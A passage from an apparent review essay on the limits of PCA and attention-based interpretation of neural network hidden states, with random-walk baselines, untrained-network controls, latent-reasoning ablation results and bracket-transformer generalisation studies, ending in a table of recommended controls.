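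Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analyzed plots of a network's weights during training, but the same mathematics gives a better baseline for plots of hidden states. A single random path of ten points in many dimensions would have about 85% of its variance in three components. That is much closer to the 96.4% in Mirjanić and colleagues' per-step plot than the even-spread baseline is. Much of the 96.4% could therefore come from the movement their runs share, whatever its shape.

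A random walk can appear to slow down when projected. Along the first component of the ten-point path, the last step looks a third as long as a step in the middle, although all the steps are about equally long in the full space. But the projection shortens the first step just as much, and Mirjanić and colleagues' runs began with long steps, so at least some of their slowing is probably real. Measuring the steps in all 128 dimensions would avoid this distortion.

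Neuroscientists face similar artefacts. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Shinn's result that PCA finds oscillating components in signals that vary smoothly and are shifted relative to one another. Plotting these components against one another often gives shapes that seem easy to interpret.

### Order in untrained networks

Some of the order in a plot may come from the inputs. *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues, 2021) applies PCA to the hidden vectors of networks trained to control a simulated robot gripper, and colours each point by the reward the gripper received. Some networks received raw camera images, while others received short codes from a separate network already trained to compress the images.

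In the trained networks, whether they received codes or images, points with similar rewards lay close together. The untrained network that received codes showed a similar level of order, but the untrained network that received images did not. The codes evidently had this structure already, and the random weights preserved it. The same order appeared with four different ways of choosing those weights.

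Inherited order may still be useful. When the object was always in the same place, the networks that received codes picked it up almost every time after 10,000 attempts, while those that received images did so about 20% of the time. McInroe and colleagues attribute this faster learning to the inherited order. To see what training added, a researcher has to look for order that the untrained network lacks, as Gomezjurado Gonzalez did.

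### Structure that PCA can't see

PCA can miss a feature even when researchers have unlimited data. Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026), in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, constructed data in which this happens. Apart from some scaling, each data point is

$$x = \lambda u + S(\nu v + z)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are fixed directions, $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are numbers that vary from point to point, and $z$ is random noise. The matrix $S$ shrinks the data along $v$ just enough that the variance there is no larger than that of the noise in other directions.

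The two numbers depend on each other but are uncorrelated. For example, $\lambda$ could be −1 or 1 a quarter of the time each and 0 otherwise, with $\nu = 1$ whenever $\lambda$ is −1 or 1, and $\nu = -1$ whenever it is 0. Knowing $\lambda$ then tells you $\nu$ exactly. But the products of the two average to zero, because the cases with $\lambda = -1$ and $\lambda = 1$ cancel out. The covariance matrix is

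$$C = I + \mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]\, u u^{\top}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The direction $v$ doesn't appear in it, so PCA has no way to find $v$.

Conde Mendes and colleagues showed that a nonlinear network with one hidden unit can find both directions by learning to compress each point to a single number and then reconstruct it. A ReLU can work as the nonlinear function for this kind of dependence, but squaring can't. The nonlinear network had a higher reconstruction error than PCA, even though it found more of the structure.

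Networks trained to execute algorithms may or may not contain features like this. Friedman and colleagues provide more direct evidence that useful features can have little variance. More flexible methods may recover such features, but Dyer and Kording warn that these methods can also create patterns that aren't in the data. One method designed to look for rotations has produced them from data that contained none.

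### Visible patterns without an effect

Even a real pattern may not affect the model's answer. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, studied language models that reason in hidden states instead of words. Between the question and the answer, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input several times. The researchers call each of these states a latent thought.

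Earlier researchers had seen what looked like breadth-first search in one such model, Coconut. On problems that required following links through a graph, it seemed to explore several nodes at once and then settle on those that led to the target. Aswal and colleagues trained a control with the same lesson plan but gave it fixed, learned inputs instead of feeding hidden states back. The control showed the same pattern, so the feedback wasn't needed to produce it. When they kept the feedback but shuffled the order of the lessons, the pattern reversed.

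They also removed the latent thoughts at test time. All of these models started from the small version of GPT-2.

| Model | Graph problems | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Control without feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut with mixed lessons | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI, a second latent reasoning model | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

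Coconut's search pattern appeared on the graph problems, where removing the thoughts made almost no difference. The model might have had a backup method that made removing them harmless, so Aswal and colleagues also copied thoughts from one question into a run on another. On graph problems, this didn't restore any of the first question's answer. On arithmetic, in three of the four models, copying all the thoughts together restored more of the first question's answer than copying any other part did.

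These patterns came from the models' output probabilities, not from PCA, but the same objection applies to projections. The study also partly supports low-dimensional analysis, because the influence of the thoughts was often concentrated in a few directions, and more influential thoughts changed in a more structured way from step to step. But the researchers chose those directions for their effect on the model's error, which PCA does not take into account.

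### Predicting behaviour from observation alone

A pattern may help predict a network's behaviour even if it doesn't cause that behaviour. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 270 small transformers that judged whether strings of brackets were valid. The training data was consistent with two rules.

| String | Equal numbers of each bracket | Properly nested | Where it was used |
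|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Yes | Yes | Training |
|)) | No | No | Training |
|)( | Yes | No | Test |

All the transformers were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training. On the test strings, some followed the counting rule, some mostly followed the nesting rule, and others did something in between. A few one-layer transformers based their answers only on the first bracket.

Li and colleagues tried to predict the rule from attention patterns on training-type strings alone. In a badly nested string, more brackets have closed than opened at some point, such as the third bracket in the test string above. Some attention heads separated such positions from the others. The researchers flagged a transformer if at least one head did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings.

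Of the flagged two- and three-layer transformers, 96% went on to reject more than half of the test strings, as the nesting rule requires. The flag caught 68% of the transformers that did so. Li and colleagues then tested several predictors on transformers they hadn't used for fitting. The scores below give the chance that a predictor ranks a random nesting transformer above a random non-nesting one, so guessing scores 0.5.

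| Predictor | New transformers, familiar settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged attention head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone, such as depth | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the training settings were familiar, the settings alone predicted the rule best, so there was no need to look inside the network. They were almost useless for predicting it when they were new, but the attention patterns still helped.

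The flagged heads didn't always support the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing all attention to be uniform. Transformers whose heads always focused on the violating positions then followed the rule less closely. Those whose heads focused on violations only when the string ended in one followed it more closely, so these heads had been working against the rule even though their presence predicted that a transformer would follow it.

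The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 points on average, so an experimenter who removed heads and tested only familiar inputs would have missed most of the heads' influence. Circuit researchers face the same risk, because a part that seems unnecessary may matter on new inputs.

A second experiment gave weaker results. Li and colleagues examined 79 transformers trained to turn statements into questions, again on data that fitted two rules. Of the transformers with a telltale attention head, 76% went on to follow the grammatically correct rule, and 85% of those that followed it had the head. But these figures imply that about 67% of all the transformers followed that rule, so always guessing it would have been right that often. Removing the heads had almost no effect.

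Prediction was easier for Li and colleagues than it would be for someone studying a single unfamiliar network, because they had hundreds of transformers and knew which rules to expect. Attention patterns are also sometimes unreliable. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) describes a four-layer transformer that copied bracket strings with over 96% accuracy, although every readable attention pattern was misleading. The information could reach the output without going through attention. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge for interpretability.

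### Controls for a projection study

Take a researcher who finds orderly curves in the hidden states of a shortest-path network and wants to know whether they explain its behaviour on larger graphs. These controls would help:

| Control | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Draw the same plot for the network before training, on the same graphs | Order that comes from the inputs or the design |
| Compare each run with random paths that have the same step lengths | Curves and high explained variance that PCA would produce anyway |
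| Change the graphs by similar amounts, with and without changing the shortest routes | Clusters that reflect similar inputs instead of similar computations |
| Fit the components on small graphs, keep only those directions, and run the network on larger graphs and longer distances | A picture that is accurate only for familiar inputs |
| Remove the visible directions, and separately remove others with equal variance | Visible directions that have no special effect on the answers |
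| Repeat the study with different starting weights | Shapes that belong to one network only |

The fourth control should measure how often the simplified network gives the same answers as the original, including the same wrong answers. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because a simplified network can be more accurate than the original and still describe it poorly. The researcher should also repeat the fifth control on larger graphs, since removing a direction may do no harm on small ones.

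To test whether the plots can predict behaviour, the researcher could train many networks that are equally accurate on small graphs and divide them into two groups. The researcher would use the first group to choose a feature of the plot, such as how quickly the steps shrink, and to set a threshold for it. The researcher would then record a prediction for each network in the second group before running any of them on larger graphs. These predictions would have to be more accurate than predictions based on the training settings alone, including for settings absent from the first group.
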